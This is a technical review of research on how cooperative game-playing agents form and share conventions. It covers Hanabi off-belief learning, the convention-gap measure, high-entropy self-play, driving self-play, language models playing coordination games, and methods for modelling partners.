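Level-4 agents score 3.18 points more than level-1 agents in self-play and 2.91 more in cross-play. Unlike level-1 agents, level-4 agents benefit from inferring why their partner chose a particular move, so the difference roughly measures how much such inferences help when the partner is on the same ladder. The difference might also seem to measure the value of self-knowledge, because information about how its copy chooses hints helps a level-4 agent in self-play.

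However, a level-4 agent learns to interpret hints as if the level-3 policy had given them. Its belief network is trained on level-3 games, and the fictitious hands used in its training are those that would be likely if level 3 had made the earlier moves. If this counts as knowledge of any player, it is knowledge of the level-3 policy.

Level 1 is also a poor baseline for an agent without self-knowledge, because its learning targets assume that both players will follow its own policy in future. Without that assumption, it couldn't use hints well. Alice reveals the pet because she trained with a Bob who responds properly. The level-1 score of 20.92 already includes the benefit of fitting the copy's future behaviour, so the extra 3 points can only come from interpreting past moves.

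More than nine tenths of the gain remains in cross-play, where agents play with partners from other seeds. These partners share a public recipe, which starts with random play and applies the same procedure four times, so an agent can benefit from it without any information specific to its own training run. Part of the gain may also come from longer training, since Hu and colleagues sped up the later levels by starting each from the weights of the level before.

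The difference between an agent's own policy and its predecessor's could become very small, though. If the ladder reached a policy that the procedure no longer changed, the base and trained policies would be the same, and the agent would interpret its copy's moves using its own policy. Hu and colleagues prove that such a policy would be close to an equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing only its own play. The scores of levels 3 and 4 differ by only 0.17 points, and although similar scores don't guarantee similar play, a belief about level 3 is probably a good approximation for level 4. A level-4 agent may therefore have fairly accurate information about how its copy plays, even though it got that information by learning about a different policy.

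Private conventions also seem to add very little to the score beyond level 4. Hu and colleagues trained ordinary self-play agents on the same computing set-up with a slightly different learning method, and these agents averaged 24.27 points with their own partners, only 0.17 more than level 4.

### The convention gap

Scores show how much a team gains by going beyond literal information but not where in the game it does so. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compare how often played cards actually fail with how often they should fail according to the hints and the visible cards. For $N$ plays,

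$$\text{Convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the literal probability that play $i$ fails, and $y_i$ is 1 if it does fail and 0 if it doesn't. The gap is in percentage points and has no direct connection with the cross-play gap. It can be calculated from the games of a single pair, without swapping any partners.

Fukushima and colleagues give an example of how to calculate $\hat{p}$. Hints have established that a card is red or blue and that its rank is 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The other cards in the player's hand don't add any information. This leaves eight cards that the card could be:

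| Possible card | Copies left | Playable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4, red 5 | 1 each | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight are playable, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. A successful play adds 62.5 points to the sum, and a failed one subtracts 37.5. A player who relied on literal information would fail in 62.5% of such positions, so the average would be 0. If a player took this risk 100 times and failed only ten times, the average would be 52.5 points, which suggests that the player was using something other than the literal content of the hints to pick the right cards.

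The calculation is harder when hints have also constrained other cards in the hand, because a card in one position can't be in another. Fukushima and colleagues therefore consider the whole hand at once. Treating each card separately would overstate the gap by about 2 points in the human games they examined.

They also prove that the gap should be zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. In a simulation of over 2 million plays that met these conditions, the measured gap was −0.01 points. Therefore, if the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a gap that differs reliably from zero shows that the partner's choices carried additional information.

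A positive gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention. Fukushima and Puphal stress in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that reading it as evidence of conventions is "an interpretation, not a definition". A partner who merely tends to give hints about playable cards also produces a positive gap. In one simulation by Fukushima and colleagues, a player that always plays the hinted card reached 15.5 points with such a partner. The gap would be the same whether the player understood the hints as instructions, had adapted to the partner's habits, or was following a fixed rule that the partner had adapted to.

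A gap of zero can be misleading as well. An agent that only plays cards it knows to be safe has a gap of zero, however informative its partner's choices are. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can also cancel out.

### From level 1 to human players

Fukushima and colleagues calculated the gap for the released OBL agents, including a fifth level that Hu and colleagues had trained but not reported, and for 425 two-player games played by people on the website hanab.live.

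| Players | Literal failure probability of cards played | Actual failure rate | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| OBL level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| OBL level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| OBL level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| OBL level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

Agents at higher levels play cards with a higher expected failure rate than level-1 agents do, yet they fail less often. In 40% of its plays, a level-5 agent plays a card immediately after its partner has pointed it out by colour. These plays have an expected failure rate of 41.1% but fail only 0.8% of the time. Fukushima and Puphal attribute three quarters of the gap between the level-5 agents' expected and actual failure rates to these plays. They conclude that, to a first approximation, the agents have gradually adopted the rule that a colour hint marks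 a playable card. The rule would also explain why level-4 agents score so much higher with the colour-hint agent (21.78 points) than with the rank-hint agent (14.46).

The gap at level 1 is small but reliably above zero. One reason is that even the random base policy conveys some information in Hanabi. A hint has to point out at least one card, so a partner who chooses at random among the legal hints still reveals a little about the hand. Level-1 agents also seem to give informative hints without taking into account that their partners do the same. They learn to give useful facts, which often means pointing out playable cards. A card that such a partner hasn't pointed out is therefore less likely to be playable than the literal information suggests. When level-1 agents play their newest card without any hint about it, the play fails 13.9 points more often than that information predicts. The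 agents ignore this clue even though their partner is a copy of themselves. Having a copy as a partner doesn't help an agent interpret hints unless training rewards it for doing so.

The rule can hurt performance with a partner from another level. Fukushima and Puphal paired level 1 with level 5 and found that the level-5 agent's failure rate after a colour hint rose from about 1% to 13.3%. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scored with a copy of itself in these tests. Levels 2 to 5 play well together, averaging about 22.8 to 23.8 points in any combination. This suggests that each level adds to the conventions of the one below without replacing them.

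The gap doesn't measure skill, because people have a larger gap than any OBL level but lower scores. They averaged 18.52 points in the 425 games, compared with 24.16 for level 5. These players belong to a community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the result probably doesn't apply to casual players. A second collection from the same website, which included only games that scored at least 13 points, gave a similar gap of 27.62.

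People and agents have similar gaps in common situations. They differ mainly when a player plays a card right after a hint about a different card, as in the finesse. In the clearest cases, where no hint has pointed to the card and the partner has just hinted at another by colour, the literal risk is 69.6%, but people fail only 5.7% of the time. Level-5 agents rarely make such plays, and their gap is small when they do. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the ladder can't easily produce this convention, because each level gives a hint only the meaning it had for the level below. If no lower level uses a hint about one card to get another played, the next level has no such meaning to pick up.

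People also do well with partners they hardly know. The gap is still 22.1 points among pairs who appear together in only one game and whose members each appear in at most two games. Presumably both players had learned the community's system before they met. This is a form of cross-play in which conventions help because they come from a shared source, and the players don't otherwise need to be alike.

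The gap also depends on the partner. Fukushima and colleagues analysed an older experiment in which 228 people played with one of three hand-written programs, chosen at random for each game. Two of the programs choose hints to prompt a particular action, and the third mainly tries to be informative. People took similar literal risks with all three, playing cards that should have failed between 38% and 41% of the time. Their gaps were 24.1 and 20.2 points with the first two programs and 6.2 points with the third. The difference between the third program and the other two was about as large in comparisons of the same person's games with different programs. A convention gap therefore measures a pair of players, even when it covers only one player's moves, and it can't be attributed to that player's knowledge alone.

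### Blocking the conventions

Agents may depend on a convention in situations with a large convention gap, or they may have other ways to get the same result. Fukushima and Puphal tested this by blocking particular kinds of play in level-5 agents. They sorted the agents' plays into categories by the partner's last action, the hints the card had received, its position in the hand and the number of hint tokens. They then selected the eight categories that contributed most to the gap. When an agent chose a play from a blocked category, it had to take its next-ranked action instead. The network stayed the same, and every version of the test used the same 1,000 decks.

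Blocking any frequent play disrupts a team, whether or not the play is part of a convention. As a control, Fukushima and Puphal also blocked plays at random, at the same rates as the real blocks took effect. The difference between the two losses is an estimate of how much the blocked convention itself contributed.

| Blocked plays | Points lost | Loss from equally frequent random blocks | Difference |
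|---|---|---|---|
| Largest category | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Second-largest category | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| All eight together | 1.84 | 1.03 | 0.81 |

Blocking the eight categories one at a time lowered the score by 0.77 points in total, while blocking them together lowered it by 1.84. Both figures include the effect of general disruption. After subtracting the control, none of the single blocks clearly lowered the score, and the eight differences add up to about zero, but the joint block still lowered it by 0.81 points. This estimate is less certain than the others because the joint block took effect more often than any of the random blocks, so Fukushima and Puphal had to extrapolate from the lower rates.

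The agents seem to have several ways to use the same information. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked every play that immediately followed a colour hint about the card, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and many of the blocked plays came a turn later. The share of plays on cards with an earlier hint rose from 34% to 66%, and the failure rate in that group didn't increase. When the agents could never play a card that they knew only by its colour, they lost 5.77 points and the gap shrank to 3.5. The agents had no chance to adjust to these restrictions, and retraining them under the same restrictions would probably recover some of the points.

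The delayed plays show that the convention is more than a response to the latest hint. Even without any blocks, level-5 agents sometimes wait before playing a card they know only by colour. These delayed plays make up less than 5% of the total, compared with about 30% for immediate ones. The gap for delayed plays is smaller (41 points compared with 55) but still large. However, delayed plays don't require the network to represent its partner's intention. Its input keeps a record of what the hints have revealed about each card, so a learned tendency to play cards with a known colour and an unknown rank could produce the same delay.

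## Separately trained agents that do coordinate

Other-play and off-belief learning both change self-play so that agents can't benefit from certain conventions. Forkel and colleagues found that plain self-play can also produce agents that play well with partners from other training runs, if training rewards them strongly enough for keeping their actions random. In two-player Hanabi, their agents average 24.48 points with copies of themselves and 24.45 with agents from other runs.

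### Rewarding random play

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices among the available actions:

$$\text{Ent}(\pi(\cdot \mid \tau)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tau) \log \pi(a \mid \tau)$$

A policy's entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularization adds a bonus at every step equal to this entropy times the entropy coefficient, $\alpha$.

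Forkel and colleagues analyse a policy stored as a table, with separate probabilities for every situation a player can face. Once training no longer changes such a policy, it satisfies

$$\pi(a \mid \tau) \propto \exp\big(Q(a \mid \tau)/\alpha\big)$$

where $Q$ is the average number of points still to come after action $a$. Off-belief learning uses a rule of the same form, with the temperature $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$. But off-belief learning calculates $Q$ from a belief that the base policy fixes in advance. Here $Q$ depends on how the players actually behave, so several policies may satisfy the equation, each with its own conventions.

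A high coefficient removes the extra solutions. In the three-action game described earlier, the first two actions earn 2 points if the players match and lose 2 if they don't, while the third safely earns 1. If one player slightly prefers the first action to the second, that action becomes more valuable to the other player, who then comes to prefer it too. According to the equation, the second player's preference is about 1.08 times as large as the first player's at a coefficient of 1.0, so an accidental preference grows, but about 0.93 times as large at 1.2, so it dies out. When Forkel and colleagues trained agents with coefficients from 0.4 to 1.4, separate runs became compatible between 1.0 and 1.2.

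At 1.2, each player chooses the third action about 44% of the time and each of the others about 28%, for an average of 0.69 points. The agents only need this randomness while they are learning, so after training, Forkel and colleagues make every agent always take its most probable action, a step they call greedification. Both players then always choose the third action and earn 1 point.

### The theorem and its scope

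Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for the entropy coefficient. Above it, training leads to the same policy from every starting point, and every symmetry of the game leaves that policy unchanged.

The proof starts with training on entropy alone, without the game's rewards. The only policy this training leaves unchanged, its only fixed point, is completely random play. Adding a small amount of reward shifts this fixed point slightly without creating another one nearby. There are none further away either, because a high entropy coefficient pulls the policy close to random play wherever it starts. Relabelling the game by one of its symmetries keeps the rules the same, so it turns a fixed point into a fixed point. Since there is only one, the relabelled policy must be the original one. Unlike other-play, this method doesn't require anyone to list the symmetries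 in advance.

The theorem also covers choices that no symmetry connects, such as whether a colour hint or a rank hint should mean "play this card". Since there is only one resting point, agents from every run must make those choices the same way too.

However, the theorem only covers an idealized form of training. The policy has to be a table, whereas a Hanabi agent uses a neural network, in which learning about one situation also changes behaviour in others. Training must also follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the theorem also covered ordinary steps and noisy estimates of the gradient, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding a mistake in its proof. They still believe the result is true. For ordinary steps, they can say only that if training above the threshold settles, it settles on the same policy.

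It also matters that the theorem's bonus rewards an agent for being random now but not for reaching positions where it can be random later. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, another common method, rewards both, so a high coefficient may not help. Suppose that players who earn 2 points in the three-action game go on to a second round with ten choices, all worth nothing. The large amount of entropy available in that round gives players a new reason to match on the first or second action, and raising the coefficient makes that reason stronger.

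### Results in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues used IPPO, as in their low-entropy runs, with one network playing every seat. They first tried ten entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10 in the two-player game. A coefficient of 0.05 gave the best cross-play score, so they trained new agents with that value to check that the score wasn't due to luck.

| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
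|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With a coefficient of 0.01, the average cross-play scores were 15.45 for two players and below 4 for three or more. Raising the coefficient in the two-player game increased the average score with separately trained partners by 9 points and reduced the score with copies of the same agent by 0.03. Switching to a network that processes public and private information separately reduced the five-player gap from about 2 points to 0.14. Agents trained with slightly different coefficients also played together almost perfectly, as long as both coefficients were high enough.

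The coefficient isn't the only setting that matters. IPPO judges an action partly by the points that follow and partly by the predictions of a second network, the critic. A setting called $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ determines the mixture, and lower values rely more on the critic. Forkel and colleagues varied it while keeping the entropy coefficient at 0.05:

| $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ | Self-play | Cross-play |
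|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.80 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.90 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1.00 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

The first four self-play scores are within 0.2 points of each other, but the cross-play scores range from about 8 to 24. Forkel and colleagues suggest that a critic's errors can favour one colour over another, and that the policy then learns the same preference. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is zero in the last row because the agents play equally badly with any partner.

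Each row summarizes only four agents, and such small groups can differ a lot. In this second experiment, the four agents trained with a coefficient of 0.01 and a $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$ of 0.90 averaged 22.78 in cross-play, but the group that averaged 15.45 had the same two settings, according to the paper. The high-entropy result is more reliable because it held in two separate groups of agents and with both types of network.

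### A small gap with strong conventions

The cross-play score of 24.45 is about 3.5 points higher than the 20.92 that level-1 off-belief agents score using only literal information. Some of the difference could come from better training. When Forkel and colleagues trained their own off-belief agents for the three-player game, those agents scored over a point higher at level 4 than the original ones. But 3.5 points is a lot for better training to explain, so the high-entropy agents probably get more from hints than their literal content. Forkel and colleagues didn't measure this directly, for example by calculating the convention gap.

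If these agents do use conventions, every run must have found nearly the same ones. The cross-play gap therefore measures how much conventions differ between runs, which depends on how arbitrary the conventions are, rather than how much an agent relies on them. The off-belief agents also support this. At level 4 they have a convention gap of almost 20 percentage points, but they lose only 0.34 points when they play with agents from other runs.

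The gap between self-play and cross-play scores is a limited measure of self-knowledge. A high-entropy agent trains only with copies of itself, so it learns to read hints from a partner that gives them the same way it does. If low-entropy self-play teaches an agent something about itself, high-entropy self-play presumably does too. But what the high-entropy agent learns is also true of agents from other runs, so a cross-play test can't detect it.

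### Where high entropy fails

In the cat/dog game, whether high entropy works depends on the penalty for revealing the pet. When the penalty is 3 points, Forkel and colleagues found that agents stopped using a code at an entropy coefficient of about 8. Coefficients depend on the size of a game's rewards, so this one isn't comparable with the 0.05 in Hanabi. Between 7.5 and 7.9, Alice preferred to reveal the pet, but Bob would still have guessed if he had seen a signal. From 8.1 upwards he would have bailed out, and after greedification all pairs scored 7 points.

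When the penalty for revealing the pet is 8 points, revealing is still the best policy without a code, because it earns 10 − 8 = 2 points. But above the threshold, Alice learns to bail out for 1 point because she can't rely on Bob to guess correctly. According to the equation, at a coefficient of 8.1, a Bob who has seen the pet names it correctly only about 71% of the time. He bails out 23% of the time and guesses wrong 6% of the time, for an average of 6.7 points before the penalty for revealing.

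| Alice's action | Average score if revealing costs 3 | Average score if revealing costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal "on" or "off" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reveal the pet | 3.7 | −1.3 |
| Bail out | 1 | 1 |

Greedification makes Bob reliable, but by then Alice has already learned to bail out. At lower coefficients, Bob would be reliable enough during training, but the pair would develop a code.

Agents trained with high entropy can also miss an option that stands out. In another of Forkel and colleagues' games, two players earn 3 points for matching on either of two actions and 2 points for matching on a third. Players who have no way to choose between the first two actions match on them only half the time and average 1.5 points, so the third action is better. But when the partner acts almost at random, the 3-point actions earn more on average, and greedified agents choose one of them. Agents trained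 with other-play would choose the third action, as they chose the 0.9 lever.

The same problem can arise in larger games. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only when the coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well. In Overcooked, by contrast, the cross-play scores of greedified agents sometimes kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.50. The earlier Overcooked studies known to Forkel and colleagues used at most 0.1.

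### Driving agents with a common start

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, also found no cross-play gap, and they used almost no entropy regularization. They wanted to adapt a driving policy to a new city without recordings of people driving there. Their method, NOMAD, works like this:

- Train a policy to imitate human drivers in one city, such as Boston.
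- Build a simulator from a map of the new city, such as Singapore, and place cars and destinations on its roads.
- Let copies of the policy drive all the cars. Each car gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
- Penalize the policy for moving away from the original imitation of human driving.

The last step changes the training objective to

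$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - 0.08\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

where $J_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual objective, $\pi^0$ is the original policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the one in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. It is especially large when the new policy has almost stopped taking actions that the original often took.

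The original Boston policy reached its destination in 42% of the Singapore tests. After self-play, it did so in 87% to 94% of them, depending on the stage of training. To test for private conventions, Wang and colleagues took five training runs with different seeds and tried every pairing at 19 stages of training. The average success rates in self-play and cross-play never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points, and both were 94.3% at the stage with the highest success rate.

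Wang and colleagues think the runs agree because they all start from the policy that imitates people and training keeps them close to it. This is plausible, but sharing a starting policy makes the runs much less independent than Hanabi agents whose networks start from random weights, because that policy could give every run the same conventions before self-play begins.

The task may also leave few conventions for the policies to disagree on. Which side of the road to drive on is the standard example of a convention, but here the map and the cars' starting positions largely determine it. Most failures also had little to do with other drivers. The original Boston policy failed in 57.7% of the Singapore tests, but it failed with a collision in only 3.9% of them. Far more often, the car left the road or ran out of time. Two policies with conflicting habits might therefore have similar success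 rates because their cars seldom need to coordinate.

The effect of the common start remains untested, because the cross-play results cover only runs that had it. Wang and colleagues also trained five runs from random weights, with no penalty for moving away from human driving. The resulting agents succeeded in about 99% of tests, although their driving was less realistic. Testing these runs in cross-play would be one way to find out how much the common start matters.

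Another experiment suggests that the agents do have expectations about other drivers. Wang and colleagues let the policy control one car while the others followed recorded human journeys, and that car reached its destination less often than in self-play. They attribute this to the loss of conventions from self-play, since the policy may have learned to merge or give way expecting others to respond. But recorded cars can't respond to anything, so a human driver might also have trouble with them.

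### Language models as partners

Large language models can play a cooperative game from a written description, without practising it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they coordinate in nine simple games. In one set-up, the model reads the rules, its role and the history of the game, and chooses an action. In the other, it writes a program that plays all the roles. The researchers told the models that they would play with independently developed partners and should try to score well.

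"Self-play" here means that the same model fills both roles, or that the two halves of one program play together, without any training that adjusts the players to each other. In cross-play, a program can be paired with one that the same model wrote separately or with one from a different model. Programs scored clearly lower in both kinds of cross-play than in self-play. A model that writes a program for both players can make the two halves fit together, much as self-play training does, but another program may contain a different solution.

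Models that choose their own actions often failed even when paired with a copy of themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 had high failure rates in seven of the nine games when the same model played both roles. In the cat/dog game, where revealing the pet reduced the score by 5 points, pairs of different models generally scored far less than the 5 points they could have earned by revealing it. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, but GPT-5.2 read it as a dog. Each wrote that its choice was the usual or natural one, although Gemini had also written that there was no real reason to prefer either code.

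Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the same code in both roles, so it coordinated with a copy of itself. The pair looks like a self-play pair with a private convention, even though the model never trained on the game. Copies of a model have the same habits, and here those habits happen to match across the two roles.

Separately trained agents usually don't coordinate. When Hayler and colleagues gave models the same position 100 times, several turned the light on whether they saw a cat or a dog, so the signal conveyed nothing about the pet, even to a copy of the same model. The two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did better because they revealed the pet when playing Alice and bailed out when playing Bob if they saw only a signal.

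Hayler and colleagues also told each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself. A model that consistently treated one code as natural could have used this information to earn the full 10 points, but coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 went from revealing the pet about 75% of the time to about 5%, and the rest of the time it now turned the light on for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think went from revealing a dog more than 95% of the time to around 50%.

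An agent can be paired with a copy of itself, and be told so, without knowing how the copy will interpret a signal. By contrast, nobody tells a self-play agent in Hanabi that its partner is a copy, but training matches how it reads hints to how it gives them. The language models' results show that being copies contributes little to coordination without that training.

### Conventions from a common source

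In some games, different language models find the same convention. One of Hayler and colleagues' games has two equally good codes and a safe alternative, like the cat/dog game, but its observations are called A and C and its actions are numbered. The programs scored almost perfectly in cross-play because the models independently paired A with 1 and C with 2. Methods such as other-play and off-belief learning ignore the names and would choose the safe alternative, which scores lower.

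The rules don't favor this convention over others, but the models' knowledge of it comes from a common source, the order of the alphabet. Similarly, human Hanabi players coordinate with strangers who have learned the same published system. In both cases, players can depend completely on a convention without a large cross-play gap.

Putting the names in order doesn't always help, because the models often disagree about the order. In the cat/dog game, some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so paired "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and so paired "cat" with "off". In German, the animals' order is reversed because *Hund* comes before *Katze*. Names can also conflict with rewards. In one game, players could match on a lever worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, or on a lever marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow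 in all six runs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward.

To reduce such failures, Hayler and colleagues propose that developers add the same short set of principles to their models' instructions. Under the version they wrote by hand, a model should avoid any signal it could replace with an equivalent one and any division of roles it could reverse. With these instructions, models in the cat/dog game consistently revealed the pet. Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But the instructions also made models too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option in games where players could have formed a convention during play.

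Many of these models are no longer the newest, but stronger models don't reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the pet much less often than GPT-5.2. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reveal it more often, but made some smaller models reveal it less often.

### Settling on a convention during play

Agents can also learn several conventions and work out which to use when they meet a partner. A common method is to train a varied group of self-play agents and then train a new agent to play well with all of them. *ConventionPlay* points out that each training partner sticks to one convention, so the new agent learns to always follow its partner, even when the partner could have switched to a better one.

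The method in *ConventionPlay* therefore trains agents at three levels:

- Agents at the first level train in self-play, and each learns a single convention.
- Agents at the second level learn to adapt to partners from the first, but each practises with only some of the conventions.
- The final agent trains with partners from both levels. Its network has a memory, so it can use what happens early in a game to decide how to play the rest.

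Suppose one convention is worth 10 points and another 6, and the partner begins with the second. An agent that can only follow its partner would get 6 points. The final agent has an incentive to try the better convention first. If the partner goes along, they earn 10 points, and if not, the agent can return to the 6-point one.

The program decides which first-level agents share a convention by grouping those with similar rows in the cross-play matrix. In the invented matrix near the start of this report, A and C would form one group and B another. A second grouping method assumes that any two agents with the same convention play well together. This assumption fails if the players must take different roles and the game doesn't assign those roles.

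*ConventionPlay* reports that its agents outperform agents from existing methods when their partners can follow more than one convention. Such an agent may play well with many partners it hasn't trained with, but it still relies on conventions in every game. It learned them from a group of other agents rather than from a copy of itself, and it has to observe its current partner to know which one to use.

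## What agents encode about copies and partners

An agent that can follow several conventions has to keep track of which one its current partner is using. An agent trained only with copies of itself doesn't have to, although its responses also suit its partner. Cross-play scores can't show what either agent has stored about the other player. In some designs this is clear because the programmers built a model of the other player into the agent. For other designs, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity or infer it from how the agent plays.

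### The Bayesian Action Decoder

The most explicit design is the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), in which Foerster and colleagues had the program itself apply Bayes' rule to each move. Every player keeps a public belief, which gives the probability of each possible hand based only on what everyone at the table can see. A turn works like this:

- A network uses the public belief and the visible cards to choose a complete plan for the player whose turn it is. The plan assigns an action to every hand the player might see the partner holding.
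- The player looks at the partner's actual hand and takes the action that the plan assigns to it.
- Everyone updates the public belief by removing the hands for which the plan would have produced a different action.

If $f$ is what the acting player privately sees, $u$ is the action and $\hat\pi$ is the plan, the last step is

$$P(f \mid u) \propto \mathbb{1}[\hat\pi(f) = u]\; P(f)$$

where the term in the middle is 1 if the plan assigns $u$ to $f$ and 0 otherwise. For example, if the plan is to hint "red" only when the partner's newest card is playable, a red hint removes every hand whose newest card isn't playable. Hanabi has too many possible hands to check them all, so the program estimates the result from a sample and stores a separate set of probabilities for each card.

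The trained agents averaged 24.17 points in two-player Hanabi. One of their conventions was much like this example. After a hint of "red" or "yellow", the partner next played its newest card more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information came from conventions and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

The update works only if the players know the plan. They therefore all need the same policy and a random seed, shared before the game, so that they draw the same plan. When an agent plays with a copy, this policy is its own, but the calculation doesn't depend on that. Foerster and colleagues compare the part that chooses plans to a third party who sees only public information and tells each player what to do. An outside observer with the policy and the seed could calculate the same belief.

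With a partner from another training run, the calculation would remove hands according to a plan the partner never followed. The program mixes in 1% of a belief based on literal information to keep the calculation stable, so it would never rule out the true hand completely, but it could still assign a high probability to a wrong one.

### Self Other-Modeling

In BAD, the players share a policy by design. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) proposed Self Other-Modeling (SOM), a method for agents that can only assume the other player is like them. A SOM agent infers the other player's goal by finding the goal that would have made the agent itself act the same way.

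One of their tests is a cooperative game in which two players collect coins of three colours on a grid. Each player has a secret target colour. The team's reward is

$$R = n_1^2 + n_2^2 - n_3^2$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of coins collected in the two target colours and $n_3$ is the number in the third. There are four coins of each colour, so collecting all the target coins and no others earns 32 points, while collecting every coin earns 16. A player who knows only its own colour can't tell which of the other two to avoid.

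A SOM agent's network takes three inputs: the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the other player's goal. The agent uses the network in two ways.

- To act, it enters its own position and goal in the usual places and chooses from the actions that the network recommends.
- To interpret the other player, it swaps the inputs so that the network recommends actions for that player. It then adjusts its estimate of the other player's goal, without changing the network's weights, until the network assigns a higher probability to the action the player actually took.

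The agent normally makes ten such adjustments after each observed move, and uses the new estimate when it next acts.

SOM agents collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Agents trained with three other methods collected about equal numbers of both, even though agents trained with two of these methods learned to predict the other player's next action with about 50% accuracy. Across the coin game and two other games, SOM agents correctly inferred the other player's goal in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes.

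The method also requires an agent to have learned the other player's role. In another game, one player must stand on a switch to hold a door open while its partner walks through to a goal. An agent can interpret its partner walking towards the door only if it has learned to do that itself. SOM's advantage over the other methods was smaller in this game.

SOM uses the agent's own policy more literally than BAD does, because the same weights choose the agent's actions and predict the other player's. The other player isn't a copy, since each agent has its own weights. The method works because agents that learn the same game together become similar enough for one agent's weights to predict the other's actions. Raileanu and colleagues leave for future work the cases where the partner is unlike the agent or first meets it after training.

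In both methods, the program runs the policy on hypothetical inputs and compares the results with what the other player did, so the network doesn't need to contain a description of its own policy. The Hanabi agents in the earlier cross-play experiments weren't built to make this comparison, so if they model their partners at all, they must have learned to from the rewards.

### Looking for partners inside a network

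Networks can learn to store information about a partner without a special module. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to play Overcooked with a range of partners. They rewarded the agents for making and delivering soup, but not for predicting or describing their partners.

Each partner could do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup, and partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions in each job. During training the waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps, chosen separately for each job. In the tests they came from a different list, ranging from 0 to 10. The agent had no direct information about the waits, but it could tell the partner which job to do, so learning how fast the partner was at each job would help it deliver more soup.

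Agents trained with varied partners delivered more soup with unfamiliar partners than either recurrent agents trained with a single partner or agents without memory. They were also better at giving each partner the job that partner was faster at.

Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the networks had stored. Each probe was a simple classifier that tried to identify the partner's speed at one of the jobs from the network's hidden state, the set of numbers it carries from one step to the next. At the start of a game, these probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the game went on, so the agents were picking up information about the partner's speed during play.

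Accuracy also depended on how the agents had trained:

| Training partners | Could the agent choose the partner's job? | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Yes | Highest |
| Always the same | Presumably | Intermediate |
| Varied | No | Lowest |

The agents in the last row met the full range of partners but had little use for information about a partner's speed, and their networks stored less of it. This is the evidence for the title's claim that partner modelling emerges only when it matters.

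The agents in the middle row had trained with only one partner, so they had no reason to learn to tell partners apart, yet probes could still read a new partner's speed from their hidden states. A kitchen presumably looks different after a while with a slow server than with a fast one, and any memory of the kitchen will contain traces of that difference. The probes show that information about speed is present, but not that the agents use it.

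Swapping partners during a game gives better evidence that agents use what they encode about a partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents with occasional swaps, then tested them in games where a partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agents moved the new partner to its better job. The agents' hidden states also came to resemble those from games played with that kind of partner throughout. But a swap changes what the agent sees as well as what it remembers. Editing the hidden state while keeping the kitchen and the partner the same would be a more direct test. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related future experiment in which an agent starts a new game with its memory from an earlier one.

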